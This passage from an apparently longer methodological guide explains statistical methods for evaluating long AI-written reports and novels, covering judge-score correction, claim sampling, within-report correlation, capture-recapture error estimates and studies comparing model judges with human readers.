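The basic correction gives every document the same chance of reaching an expert. Kim's version allows different chances and uses a doubly robust estimator, a method from the study of missing data. If some documents have no expert grade, an evaluator can fill the gaps with predictions, which works if the predictions are right on average. Alternatively, the evaluator can give each graded document more weight the less likely it was to be chosen, which works if those chances are correct. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and needs only one of them to be right:

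corrected mean = average over all N documents of [f + (d/π)(y − f)]

Here f is the expert grade predicted from the judge's score, π is the document's chance of going to an expert, and d is 1 if an expert graded it and 0 otherwise. A graded document that had a one-in-ten chance of going to an expert represents ten like it, so its error counts ten times. The evaluator sets π, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge is badly wrong. When π is n/N for every document and f is the judge's raw score, the formula reduces to the one for the market reports.

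Kim recommends sending experts a larger share of the documents on which the judge predicts their grades poorly. In her example, the judge scores 500 documents of each of two types, with a ρ² of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. To match 200 expert grades, the most efficient design needs 94, with 33 on the first type and 61 on the second. Another valid design needs 195, but few evaluators would choose it because it sends experts 150 documents of the first type, where the judge already predicts expert grades well. Sending experts an equal share of both types takes about 101 grades, so the best unequal split saves only about seven. In Kim's own comparisons, unequal shares save about 2% over equal shares when the types differ moderately and up to 12.9% when they differ greatly.

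### Choosing documents well or correcting scores afterwards

An evaluator can also use the judge's scores to choose a balanced sample. With the 200 market reports, the evaluator would sort them by judge score, divide them into five groups of 40, and draw four at random from each group for the experts to grade. The estimate is then the average of the 20 expert grades. In the original example, the correction lowered the experts' mean by 0.2 because they had received slightly better reports than usual. A balanced sample would have largely prevented that imbalance.

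*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step contributes. It used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, and human checks on whether cited sources supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. People had already judged every item, so the researchers could hide most of the verdicts, apply each method, and compare its estimate with the true average. In the main tests, the methods used a quarter of the verdicts.

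Without the balanced sample, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true result) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Once the sample was balanced across ten groups, even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing the ideal weights, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Correcting with a separate weight for each group, estimated from the available verdicts, made the preference results 3% to 9% worse. With no balancing, the same kind of correction reduced the error by 5% to 38%. Balancing and correcting therefore mostly use the same information, so an evaluator who does one gains little from adding the other.

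Liu and colleagues also tried sending more items to people where the judge seemed uncertain. Compared with equal shares, this cut the error by 49.5% for one system and raised it by 71.7% for another. For the second system, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be supported, when only 77% were, so people checked five of them instead of 25. Kim's advice depends on how well the judge predicts expert grades, which is safer than relying on its confidence. However, estimating this for each type of document takes expert grades that a small study may not have. Equal shares are the better default unless earlier studies show where the judge makes mistakes.

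Dividing human verdicts unevenly can make most systems' scores more accurate and still lead to the wrong choice between systems more often. With 250 human verdicts per system, the uneven allocation gave more accurate scores for 13 of the 19 systems, but the wrong system came out ahead 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for equal shares. With 100 verdicts per system, the error rates were 14.2% and 10.1%.

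All these items were much shorter than reports or books, and few evaluators can get people to grade a quarter of their long documents. The balanced sample is still a good starting point because it needs no fitted weights and produces an ordinary average of expert grades. Liu and colleagues suggest using five to ten groups, or fewer if there are few human grades, because two grades per group are too few for a trustworthy interval.

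### When the judge isn't worth adding

The method needs many documents, and generating them can cost more than the expert time it saves. With 30 expert grades, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 47, so the judge adds the equivalent of 17 expert grades. For 90,000-word books, at the prices used earlier, generating the extra 270 would cost about $2,400 plus the judge's fees, while generating 17 more and paying one person to read each would cost about $5,300. For PaperBench, 270 extra runs with automatic grading would cost about $126,000, while 17 extra runs graded by hand would cost about $24,000. The method is most attractive when the documents already exist, for example because a company has used the model to write reports for a year.

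The correction also needs enough human grades to estimate the judge's error. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model and applies his 15-item minimum here too. That minimum is better justified here than for a simple success rate, because the correction depends on how two sets of scores vary together. Comparing two models on books with 30 human grades each would take 360 hours of reading.

Disagreement among experts limits how far a model judge can reduce the number of human grades needed. If two experts' grades for the same reports correlate at 0.6, even a judge that perfectly predicted everything they agree on would have a ρ² of only 0.6 with one expert's grades, so it could make those grades as informative as 2.5 times as many at most. Arawjo advises against using a judge unless human graders reach a kappa of roughly 0.6, well above the 0.43 that Lv and colleagues found for preferences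 between research reports. This threshold seems too strict, because random disagreement between graders makes the corrected result less precise without biasing it. Mistakes that experts share are worse, because the correction will move the judge's scores towards them.

The judge helps least when an evaluator wants to show that a failure is rare. Suppose the judge finds no invented court cases in 1,000 legal briefs, and experts find none in the 20 they check. The judge gave every brief the same verdict, so its verdicts can't predict which ones experts would fail. Without separate evidence that the judge reliably catches invented cases, the evaluator has only the 20 expert verdicts, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

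## Checking a sample of claims and pages within a document

An expert who has time for only three reports can still collect a hundred observations from them, because each report contains many separate claims. The evaluator lists the claims, draws a sample, and has people check each sampled claim against its source or repeat the analysis behind it. This gives a rate, such as 80% of claims correct, and examples of errors. But the rate can look more precise than it is, and some of the most serious faults aren't in any single claim.

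### Turning a report into a list of claims

Claims with citations are the easiest to check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited the citations in reports that 14 models wrote on 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences and matched each sentence with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A model judge made the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate the fact check.

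For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of pages were relevant, yet only 48% of sentences passed the fact check. A reader who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would therefore greatly overestimate how many sentences the pages support. More searching lowered the share of supported sentences. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

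Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits covered different systems and may also have used different counting rules. Onweller and colleagues' judge failed any sentence it was uncertain about, and their matching rule may test a source against a sentence the citation was not meant to support. The results also depend on how many facts each claim contains. If each fact in a report independently has a 90% chance of being right, only about 73% of sentences with three facts will be entirely right.

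An audit of citations also misses uncited claims. In DEER, Han and colleagues try to include these by tracing each one to sources that the report cited earlier. A claim can still match its source and be false because the source is wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks all of the links from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the source's reliability.

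### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

Suppose a report has 200 claims and an automatic checker flags 40 of them as doubtful. Of the flagged claims, 20 are unsupported, and so are 8 of the other 160, so the true rate of unsupported claims is 14%. An expert has time to check 40 claims and could choose them in the following ways.

| Sample of 40 claims | Unsupported claims found, on average | Raw rate | Weighted rate | Standard error |
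|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.6 | 14% | 14% | 4.9 points |
| Stratified: 8 flagged, 32 others | 5.6 | 14% | 14% | 4.2 points |
| Risk-based: 20 flagged, 20 others | 11 | 27.5% | 14% | 4.0 points |

The risk-based sample finds twice as many errors, which helps in learning how the model fails, but its raw error rate is twice the true one. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the report corrects this: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. As with uneven samples of whole documents, every claim must have a known, non-zero chance of selection for the correction to work. A poor checker can also make the estimate less precise than one from a random sample.

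In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used a risk-based sample because a research report can contain hundreds of claims and a difficult one can take hours to check. They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the report's main conclusion depends on it. In their example quotas, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2, and none from level 1. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker marked as doubtful were more likely to be selected. Experts checked about 40 claims per report.

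Apart from errors that the researchers had planted, 27% of the claims in their test set were unsupported. The test set was weighted towards important and suspicious claims, so the rate across all the claims in the reports is probably lower.

### The Kosmos accuracy check

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a research objective, it analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or the code for an analysis. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports that they describe as representative, and asked scientists with relevant expertise to mark each as supported or refuted.

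The scientists read the report for context but could not use the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. What they did next depended on the type of statement:

- For a statement based on data analysis, they analysed the same dataset themselves. The numbers didn't have to match exactly as long as the central idea held.
- For a statement from the literature, they looked for support in published papers. They were to refute it if any part was obviously wrong, but could accept it if some parts had support and others were unclear.
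- For an interpretation, they judged whether it followed from the results in the report. They were to assume that those results were correct and do no analysis.

They could also answer "unsure". Mitchener and colleagues then reviewed the statement and, if the wording was at fault, clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. Some verdicts may therefore apply to clearer statements than the ones Kosmos wrote.

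The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for interpretation. These percentages fit counts of 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, or 81 of 102 overall. The interpretation rate is based on only 19 statements, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 77% even if all 19 are independent.

The figure for interpretation is also inflated, because the scientists assumed the underlying results were correct. If mistakes in analysis and interpretation are unrelated, the chance that an interpretation and the one analysis it rests on are both right is only about 50% (0.579 × 0.855). Readers usually care most about the interpretations, so the headline figure of 79.4% probably overstates how far they can trust a Kosmos report's conclusions.

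### Why 102 claims are not 102 observations

Claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. In one refuted statement, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a correlation look much stronger than it was. Any other statement that relied on the same values would have been wrong too. According to Mitchener and colleagues, a typical account of a discovery has 25 claims from eight or nine analyses and literature searches, so each analysis or search supports about three claims on average.

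Mistakes can also share a cause in how a system is built. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) attributed 84.7% of the errors it traced in reports by AI-Q, a multi-agent research system, to the agent that coordinates the others. A weakness in that agent could affect every section of a report.

Statisticians measure this with the within-report correlation, ρ, which is 0 if claims in the same report are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. If a single claim has variance σ², the average of m claims from one report has variance

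(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. If we assume 34 statements per report and a correlation of 0.1 for Kosmos, the design effect is 1 + 33 × 0.1 = 4.3, and the effective sample size is 102/4.3, or about 24. The 95% interval for overall accuracy widens from 71–86% to about 60–91%.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.02 would give an effective sample size of 61, and one of 0.3 would give 9. Checking more statements in the same reports wouldn't help much. At a correlation of 0.1, even checking a thousand statements from each of the three reports would give an effective sample size of only 30.

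Spreading the same work over more reports helps a lot. Three statements from each of 34 reports would have an effective sample size of 85. But the checker has to get to know each new report and its data first. If that takes c times as long as checking one claim, the most efficient number of claims per report is roughly

√(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With c = 4 and ρ = 0.1, this is six claims per report.

### What three reports say about the next one

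A within-report correlation of 0.1 also implies that reports differ in accuracy. With an average accuracy of 79%, the standard deviation between reports would be √(0.1 × 0.794 × 0.206), or about 13 percentage points. If we also account for uncertainty about the average, the next report could plausibly be anywhere from 50% accurate to almost perfect. This assumes that the next report is on a similar topic and that the three chosen reports were representative.

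Three reports are also too few to measure the spread between reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues bootstrapped their 15 test reports as independent units, keeping each report's claims together, to estimate how much their fact-checking system's lead over a rival depended on the choice of reports. The lead was 14.7 points, with an interval of 7.4 to 23.3. With three reports, the bootstrap could produce only ten different combinations.

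In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently retested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology. They compared each proposed relationship with results for randomly chosen genes in the same data.

One hypothesis from Kosmos was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random sets of five genes gave one at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis. A second hypothesis was that the gene CDO1 predicts part of the response in breast cancer cells. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.4% of random genes matched it. The test of the third hypothesis, that a set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns, gave a mixed result.

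One clear success out of three is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. Repeating Kosmos's calculation might not have revealed the problem with the first hypothesis. Only the comparison with random genes showed that the pattern was not unusual.

### When experts check claims badly

Experts also make mistakes when they check single claims. In *DeepFact*, PhD students checked reports on questions from their own specialities. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. Working alone, the students classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In the test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, and the students must have accepted many false claims as true.

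The students then saw verdicts and reasons from three AI fact-checkers in turn and could change their answers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but the students clearly didn't just defer to the AI. They kept a correct answer despite a wrong AI verdict in 13.3% of cases and gave one up in 2.8%. The later rounds took about a third of the total expert effort, so asking a checker to respond to a specific objection seems to improve a claim audit with fairly little extra effort.

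Missed errors make a document look better than it is. If 20% of claims are false and the checkers miss 40% of those while wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones, they will report an error rate of 16%. The evaluator can include some claims with known answers in the sample, without telling the checkers which ones, to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake and correct the reported rate.

### Faults that average out and faults that don't

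Citation accuracy is an average over the text. If 5% of a report's citations are wrong, most of the report may still be useful, and a random sample will give a fair estimate of the error rate. A mathematical proof is different because one invalid step can make the whole proof fail. A legal argument that rests on an overturned ruling, or a forecast that uses the wrong units, can fail in the same way.

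Suppose one page of a 300-page document contains a fatal error. A reader who checks 30 random pages has a 10% chance of checking that page. If ten pages contain fatal errors, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the reader has a 50% chance of missing an error on a page they check, the chance of finding the single error falls from 10% to 5%.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the document is sound. If the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the document contains one fatal page, checking 30 pages and finding them clean lowers that chance only to 47%. The reader would have to check 285 of the 300 pages to have a 95% chance of including the fatal one.

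Choosing pages by importance works better than random sampling if the reader can tell which steps the conclusion depends on. A computer can check all of a formal proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with more than 17 million lines. No human has read all of it, but Lean has verified that the theorem follows from the axioms (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*). That verification doesn't show which parts are essential to the argument or which are redundant. Most documents have no such checker, so someone must read every part the conclusion depends on before claiming that nothing is fatally wrong.

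### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two people who check the same pages can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after its use in counting animals. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, discusses a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then

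total errors ≈ ab/c

To see why, suppose the first reader finds a share p of all E errors and the second finds a share q. If they work independently, then a is about pE, b is about qE, and c is about pqE, so ab/c is about E.

For example, two experts find 20 and 15 errors in a report, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns that the simple formula gives no indication of its accuracy. The formula also gives misleading answers in extreme cases. If one expert finds nothing that the other missed, it implies that no errors remain, and if the experts find no errors in common, it gives an infinite total.

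Chapman's version of the formula avoids the infinite answer:

(a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

This gives an estimated total of 29.5 for the example. The standard error from the usual variance formula is 3.4, so the true total could plausibly be between the 25 already found and about 36.

The bigger problem is that some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose a report contains 20 obvious errors, which each expert finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each expert finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 24, when there are 40. Together the experts have found almost 24, so they would conclude that hardly any errors are left, when about 16 remain. Two model judges that tend to miss the same errors could also make a report seem more accurate than it is.

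False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the first expert's 20 reported errors aren't real, and the second expert didn't report them, the correct estimate is 15 × 15/10 = 22.5 instead of 30. Takamatsu and colleagues show that when one list is complete and correct, the formula overstates the total by a factor of exactly 1 divided by the precision of the other list, which is the share of its entries that are real. Evaluators should therefore confirm each reported error before calculating the overlap.

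According to Takamatsu and colleagues, engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a software design. One later study tested it on four requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The method would also suit AI-written reports, and planting errors in them would show how far the estimate falls short. But even a good estimate of how many errors remain doesn't show whether any of them is fatal.

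### What claim checks miss

A report can be misleading even if every citation in it is accurate. Suppose it concludes that electric bicycles replace car journeys and cites two studies that found this, but a third study in its list of sources found that they mostly replace bus journeys. Each citation would pass a yes-or-no check, but the conclusion would be stronger than the evidence.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing" and measures it in reports by seven systems. A program extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then scores how far the conclusion overstates the combined evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. For every system and every set of questions,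 at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These rates may be too high. A human annotator scored a sample of 73 conclusions and gave at least 3 to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or more. Still, even the better systems seem to overstate a substantial share of their conclusions.

Checking a list of the report's claims won't reveal what the report omits, so Mayfield and colleagues propose two measures. The first is the share of the report's sentences that are accurate and properly cited. The second is the share of required points that the report covers, where each point is a question with a list of acceptable answers. A one-page report with ten correct sentences could score 100% on the first and almost nothing on the second. Their framework also includes whether the information fits together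 into a useful whole, but they leave measuring that to others.

Contradictions between distant sections are also hard to find by sampling. Suppose a 300-page report gives the size of a market as €2 billion on page 20 and €3 billion on page 250. Each figure may match its source. A random sample of 30 pages will include both only about 1% of the time. A better method is to extract every statement about the same quantity, person or event from the whole document and compare them. A model can do this cheaply, and an expert can then examine the conflicts.

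Checking a sample of claims can't show whether the report addresses the right question or whether its conclusion deserves the weight it gets. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy check didn't measure whether Kosmos had chosen the analyses most likely to produce interesting findings. An expert has to follow the whole argument to judge such things. If there is time for only one thorough reading, it makes sense to do it first and then spend the remaining hours checking the claims the argument depends on.

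## Judging whole books

Some of a novel's faults don't appear on any single page. The author may set up a mystery in chapter 2 and never solve it, change a character's age halfway through, or spend half the book on preparations and then rush the ending. An evaluator who checks random pages for errors will mostly miss such faults. Suppose a novel has 60 scenes and six of them are nearly the same quarrel. Five scenes picked at random will include two or more of the quarrels only about 7% of the time.

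AI-written novels seem prone to these faults. *Silicon Morality Plays*, an online progress report on generating AI novels in bulk, says that models don't keep track of which plot threads they have opened and which they have resolved.

### Strong openings and weak endings

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, looked at where in a story the quality drops. They collected 500 stories in English and Chinese by prize-winning authors, ordinary web authors and two AI models, along with AI rewrites of human stories. Two annotators read each story without knowing who wrote it, marked the well-written and badly written passages, and scored the story as a whole. The models' good passages came mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the story, while the human authors kept up their quality to the end. Wang and colleagues call this "high-starting, low-ending" and attribute it partly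 to later passages repeating earlier ones. In English, GPT-4o matched the web authors on grammar, at 4.83 out of 5, but scored 2.91 overall, compared with 4.08 for the web authors.

These were short stories, and the English ones averaged about 6,300 words, so the first half of one is about as long as a chapter of a novel. The study doesn't show whether models decline after a certain number of words or after a certain share of the work. In the first case, the decline might already appear in a novel's first chapter, but in the second, a 90,000-word novel could read well for 36,000 words or more. The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o wrote its stories in sections from an outline, which may have caused some of the repetition.

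Judging only the opening chapters can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose every chapter of a human's novel deserves 7 out of 10, while a model's 30-chapter novel starts at 8 and drops a tenth of a point with each chapter after the first. The model's novel wins on the first chapter but averages only 6.55 over the whole book. A good opening therefore doesn't show that the rest of the book is good, though a bad one is still useful evidence because few readers will continue past it.

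### Three ways for a model judge to read a book

Model judges could save years of reading if their verdicts matched readers' verdicts. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared three methods:

- In aggregation, the judge scores each chapter after seeing a summary of the earlier ones, and the evaluator averages the scores.
- With a running verdict, the judge works through the book in order and revises its review and score after every chapter.
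- In summary-based judging, a model condenses the book into a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few excerpts, and the judge scores those.

Averaging chapter scores gives the ending very little weight. If the last of 30 chapters deserves a 2 instead of an 8, the average falls by only 0.2, although a reader might feel that the ending ruined the book. A running verdict can take full account of the ending, but the judge's mistakes can build up from one update to the next. A summary can show whether the plot is resolved, but it hides slow pacing and repetition, for example when it mentions only once a quarrel that happens six times.

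Summaries can also introduce faults. For *BOOOOKSCORE*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. They found 353 problems when GPT-4 summarised each part and merged the results, and 840 when it kept updating a single summary. Most often, the summary left out something about a person, event or motive. A judge who sees only the summary may blame the book's author for these gaps. Newer models probably write better summaries, but any short summary has to leave out most of the book.

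### How closely model judges match readers

Yang and Jin built LongStoryEval, a set of 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens (about 90,000 words). Each novel has an average reader rating from the book review site Goodreads. In *ChangJuan*, Yang, Wang and Jin (2026) did the same for 300 Chinese novels, averaging 292,000 tokens, with ratings from the Chinese site Douban. Both teams also trained a small model on reader reviews. Yang and Jin tested theirs, NovelCritique, on 150 of their novels, and Yang, Wang and Jin tested theirs, CLEM, on 90.

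The table gives Kendall's correlation between each judge's scores and the readers' average ratings. It also gives the share of book pairs that each judge ranks in the same order as the readers, which follows from the correlation if ties are ignored.

| Novels | Judge and method | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongStoryEval | GPT-4o, whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% |
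| LongStoryEval | GPT-4o, running verdict | 0.109 | 55% |
| LongStoryEval | GPT-4o, summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| LongStoryEval | GPT-4o, aggregation | 0.152 | 58% |
| LongStoryEval | NovelCritique, summary | 0.277 | 64% |
| ChangJuan | Qwen3-8B, summary | 0.248 | 62% |
| ChangJuan | CLEM (Qwen3-8B after training), summary | 0.341 | 67% |
| ChangJuan | GPT-5, summary | 0.456 | 73% |
| ChangJuan | GPT-5, title and premise only | 0.209 | 60% |

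Training on reviews raised Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.248 to 0.341. The trained model still orders one pair of books in three wrongly, compared with one in two by chance. With 90 test books, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so some of the improvement could be luck. CLEM also did worse than two larger models without this training, GPT-5 and GPT-4o (0.401). GPT-4o scored much lower on LongStoryEval, which shows how strongly these figures depend on the books, readers and details of the method.

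Some of the correlation doesn't come from the text of the novel. Given only the title and premise, GPT-5 ordered 60% of pairs correctly, nearly as many as Qwen3-8B did with a summary and excerpts. GPT-5's training data may have included information about the books, or it may have predicted from the genre and premise what readers would like. An evaluator who uses such a judge on a new AI-written novel could be scoring the premise rather than the text.

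Even the best of these judges is too weak to replace readers, but it might supplement them. CLEM's squared ordinary correlation was 0.22, just above Arawjo's minimum of 0.2, and GPT-5's was 0.44, just above the 0.4 he recommends. However, these correlations are with the average opinion of many readers. A judge would correlate less with one reader's grade, and a small study has only a few grades per book.

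The results are less clear about which method is best. The running verdict came last of the three methods for all six general models that Yang and Jin tested, but the differences were small for a test of 150 books. On ChangJuan, GPT-5 did about as well with a summary (0.456) as with aggregation (0.437), although the summary was only about 4,000 tokens long. Perhaps readers' ratings depend mainly on what a summary preserves, or perhaps the judge can't use the rest.

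Some evidence supports the second explanation. GPT-5's plot scores correlated with readers' ratings at only 0.159, compared with 0.293 for plot scores that Yang and colleagues estimated from readers' own comments. They observe that models, especially weaker ones, tend to retell the plot instead of evaluating it. So the judges seem to be weak at evaluating plot, one of the main things a whole book can reveal and an excerpt can't.

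### From human books to AI-written books

LongStoryEval and ChangJuan consist of published novels, which people presumably wrote. A judge that ranks these novels reasonably well may still fail on AI-written books, because AI-written books have different faults. For instance, a judge that has learned to associate fluent prose with good novels will probably overrate a fluent book that repeats itself.

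In *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026) took ten consecutive chapters from each of 4,000 popular Chinese web novels and had a model write a synopsis of each chapter. For 100 of these novels, 24 AI models then wrote chapters from the synopses. DeepSeek-V3 scored both the human and AI chapters on eight qualities, and Lin and colleagues converted the scores into percentiles relative to the human novels. The top model, Qwen3-235B, reached the 99.9th percentile, and GPT-4o reached the 69th.

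Lin and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the level of top web novels, but the test is too narrow to support that. The synopses included the characters, main events and important scenes, so the models didn't have to invent a plot or sustain one. The eight qualities include the use of literary devices and the frequency of sensory descriptions, but not repetition, pacing or the ending. The judge did give high scores to 25 novels associated with a major Chinese literary prize, but that supports only its verdicts on human writing. Human readers in Wang and colleagues' study gave GPT-4o's Chinese stories 2.24 out of 5 overall, against 4.03 for ordinary web authors. The texts were different, but that gap is hard to reconcile with the 69th percentile.

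People who grade AI-written books don't always read them in full. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, generated books averaging 49,000 words with ten models, and annotators gave a subset of them more than 4 out of 5 for coherence. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a multilingual study that follows their work, two annotators scored five random passages from each book and then the book as a whole. Two of the criteria, how logically the story develops from beginning to end and how surprising the ending is, are difficult to judge from five passages.

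### What readers said about 41 AI novels

*AutoFiction*, a 2026 project, provides more direct evidence because it publishes complete AI-written novels and invites people to read them. The site has 41 books in various genres and collects reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and data such as reading time. In the initial feedback, readers found interesting descriptions and concepts, but the novels often fell short in long-range coherence and prose quality. Complaints included repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

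According to the University of Maryland's *Autofiction* documentation, people wrote the premises for the books and adjusted the prompts, but nobody edited the text. The models, mainly GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, outlined, drafted, reviewed and revised each novel in about 200 separate jobs. A typical 18-chapter novel would cost $120 to $250 to generate at list prices. The models' reviews check for repetition and flat dialogue, among other problems, but readers still complained about both. The team made many of the novels with earlier versions of the system, which may have lacked some of these checks.

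The readers chose to visit a site for AI fiction and picked which books to open. Some were probably enthusiasts and others may have come to look for flaws, so their average opinion could differ from the general public's in either direction. The site also labels every book as AI-generated, so the readers weren't judging blind. This matters more for ratings than for specific complaints, because a label might make someone give three stars instead of four, but anyone can check whether two chapters repeat the same idea.

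Readers who give up on a book cause a different bias. Suppose 100 people start a novel, 60 give up and would have given it 2 out of 5, and the 40 who finish give it 4. If only those who finish leave a rating, the average rating will be 4.0, although the average opinion is 2.8. There will also be fewer comments on the end of the book, where faults of plot and pacing should be most visible.

Reading time doesn't solve this problem. An hour spent on a chapter could mean that the reader was absorbed, confused or away from the screen. It is more informative to record where people stop. If n_j readers either finish chapter j or give up in it, and d_j of them give up, then

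share who reach the end = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each chapter. Someone who is still reading counts only for the chapters they have finished, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for everyone. If 5% of readers give up in each of 18 chapters, 40% will reach the end. A jump in one chapter's dropout rate shows roughly where the book loses its readers. But people abandon human-written novels too, so the evaluator needs some on the same site for comparison, and all of AutoFiction's books are AI-generated.

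### Sales of unlabelled books

Amazon sales allow a comparison of books without AI labels. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 genre novels sold there, almost all self-published. None disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales. On average, they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text, though one sold 80,431 copies.

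That supports the claim that a novel with a lot of AI text can sell very well. Sales are weak evidence of quality, though, because people buy a book before they read it, and covers, prices and advertising influence them. The novelists may also have edited the AI text heavily or written most of the book themselves. Ratings are somewhat better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books with AI-flagged previews had lower ratings as well as weaker sales.

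### A model trained to write books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to turn a prompt into a plan for the book, then plans for the chapters, and finally the text. They report that it beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but they compared only first chapters, and no readers took part.

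Zierstek and colleagues compared their model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using 360 prompts and seven tests based on narrative theory, such as whether the viewpoint stays under control. They think models cannot tell good writing from bad, so they had models extract specific information from each chapter and used fixed rules to decide whether the chapter passed. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on three.

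One of its largest leads was on leaving a mystery unresolved at the end of the first chapter. It passed 32.2% of the time, while both rivals passed less than 8%. It's reasonable to want this from an opening, but a model that never resolves anything would also pass. Only someone who reads the rest of the book can tell whether it resolves the mystery well.

Zierstek and colleagues examined later chapters only for how closely the text followed the chapter plans. The score fell from 73% in chapter 1 to 51% in the last chapter they evaluated, a level they consider too low for reliable book-length writing. Their results therefore support a claim about how the models compare on certain features of opening chapters, but don't show that the model writes better books than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

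### No blind comparison of complete books

Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison in which people read complete AI-written and human-written books. The nearest studies use much shorter texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers blindly compared human and AI excerpts of up to 450 words. The study defends this length partly on the grounds that people also write novels piece by piece. A novel does need good pieces, but they also have to fit together, and comparing short excerpts doesn't test that.

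The blog post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* describes a blind test by the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence, in which 964 people rated four short stories by established authors and four by ChatGPT 5. The AI stories took three of the top four places, including first. But eight stories is a small sample, no matter how many people rate them. If authorship made no difference to the ratings, AI stories would take at least three of the top four places 24% of the time. According to the post, the publisher Castalia House was planning a similar test with novels, but no result seems to have appeared.

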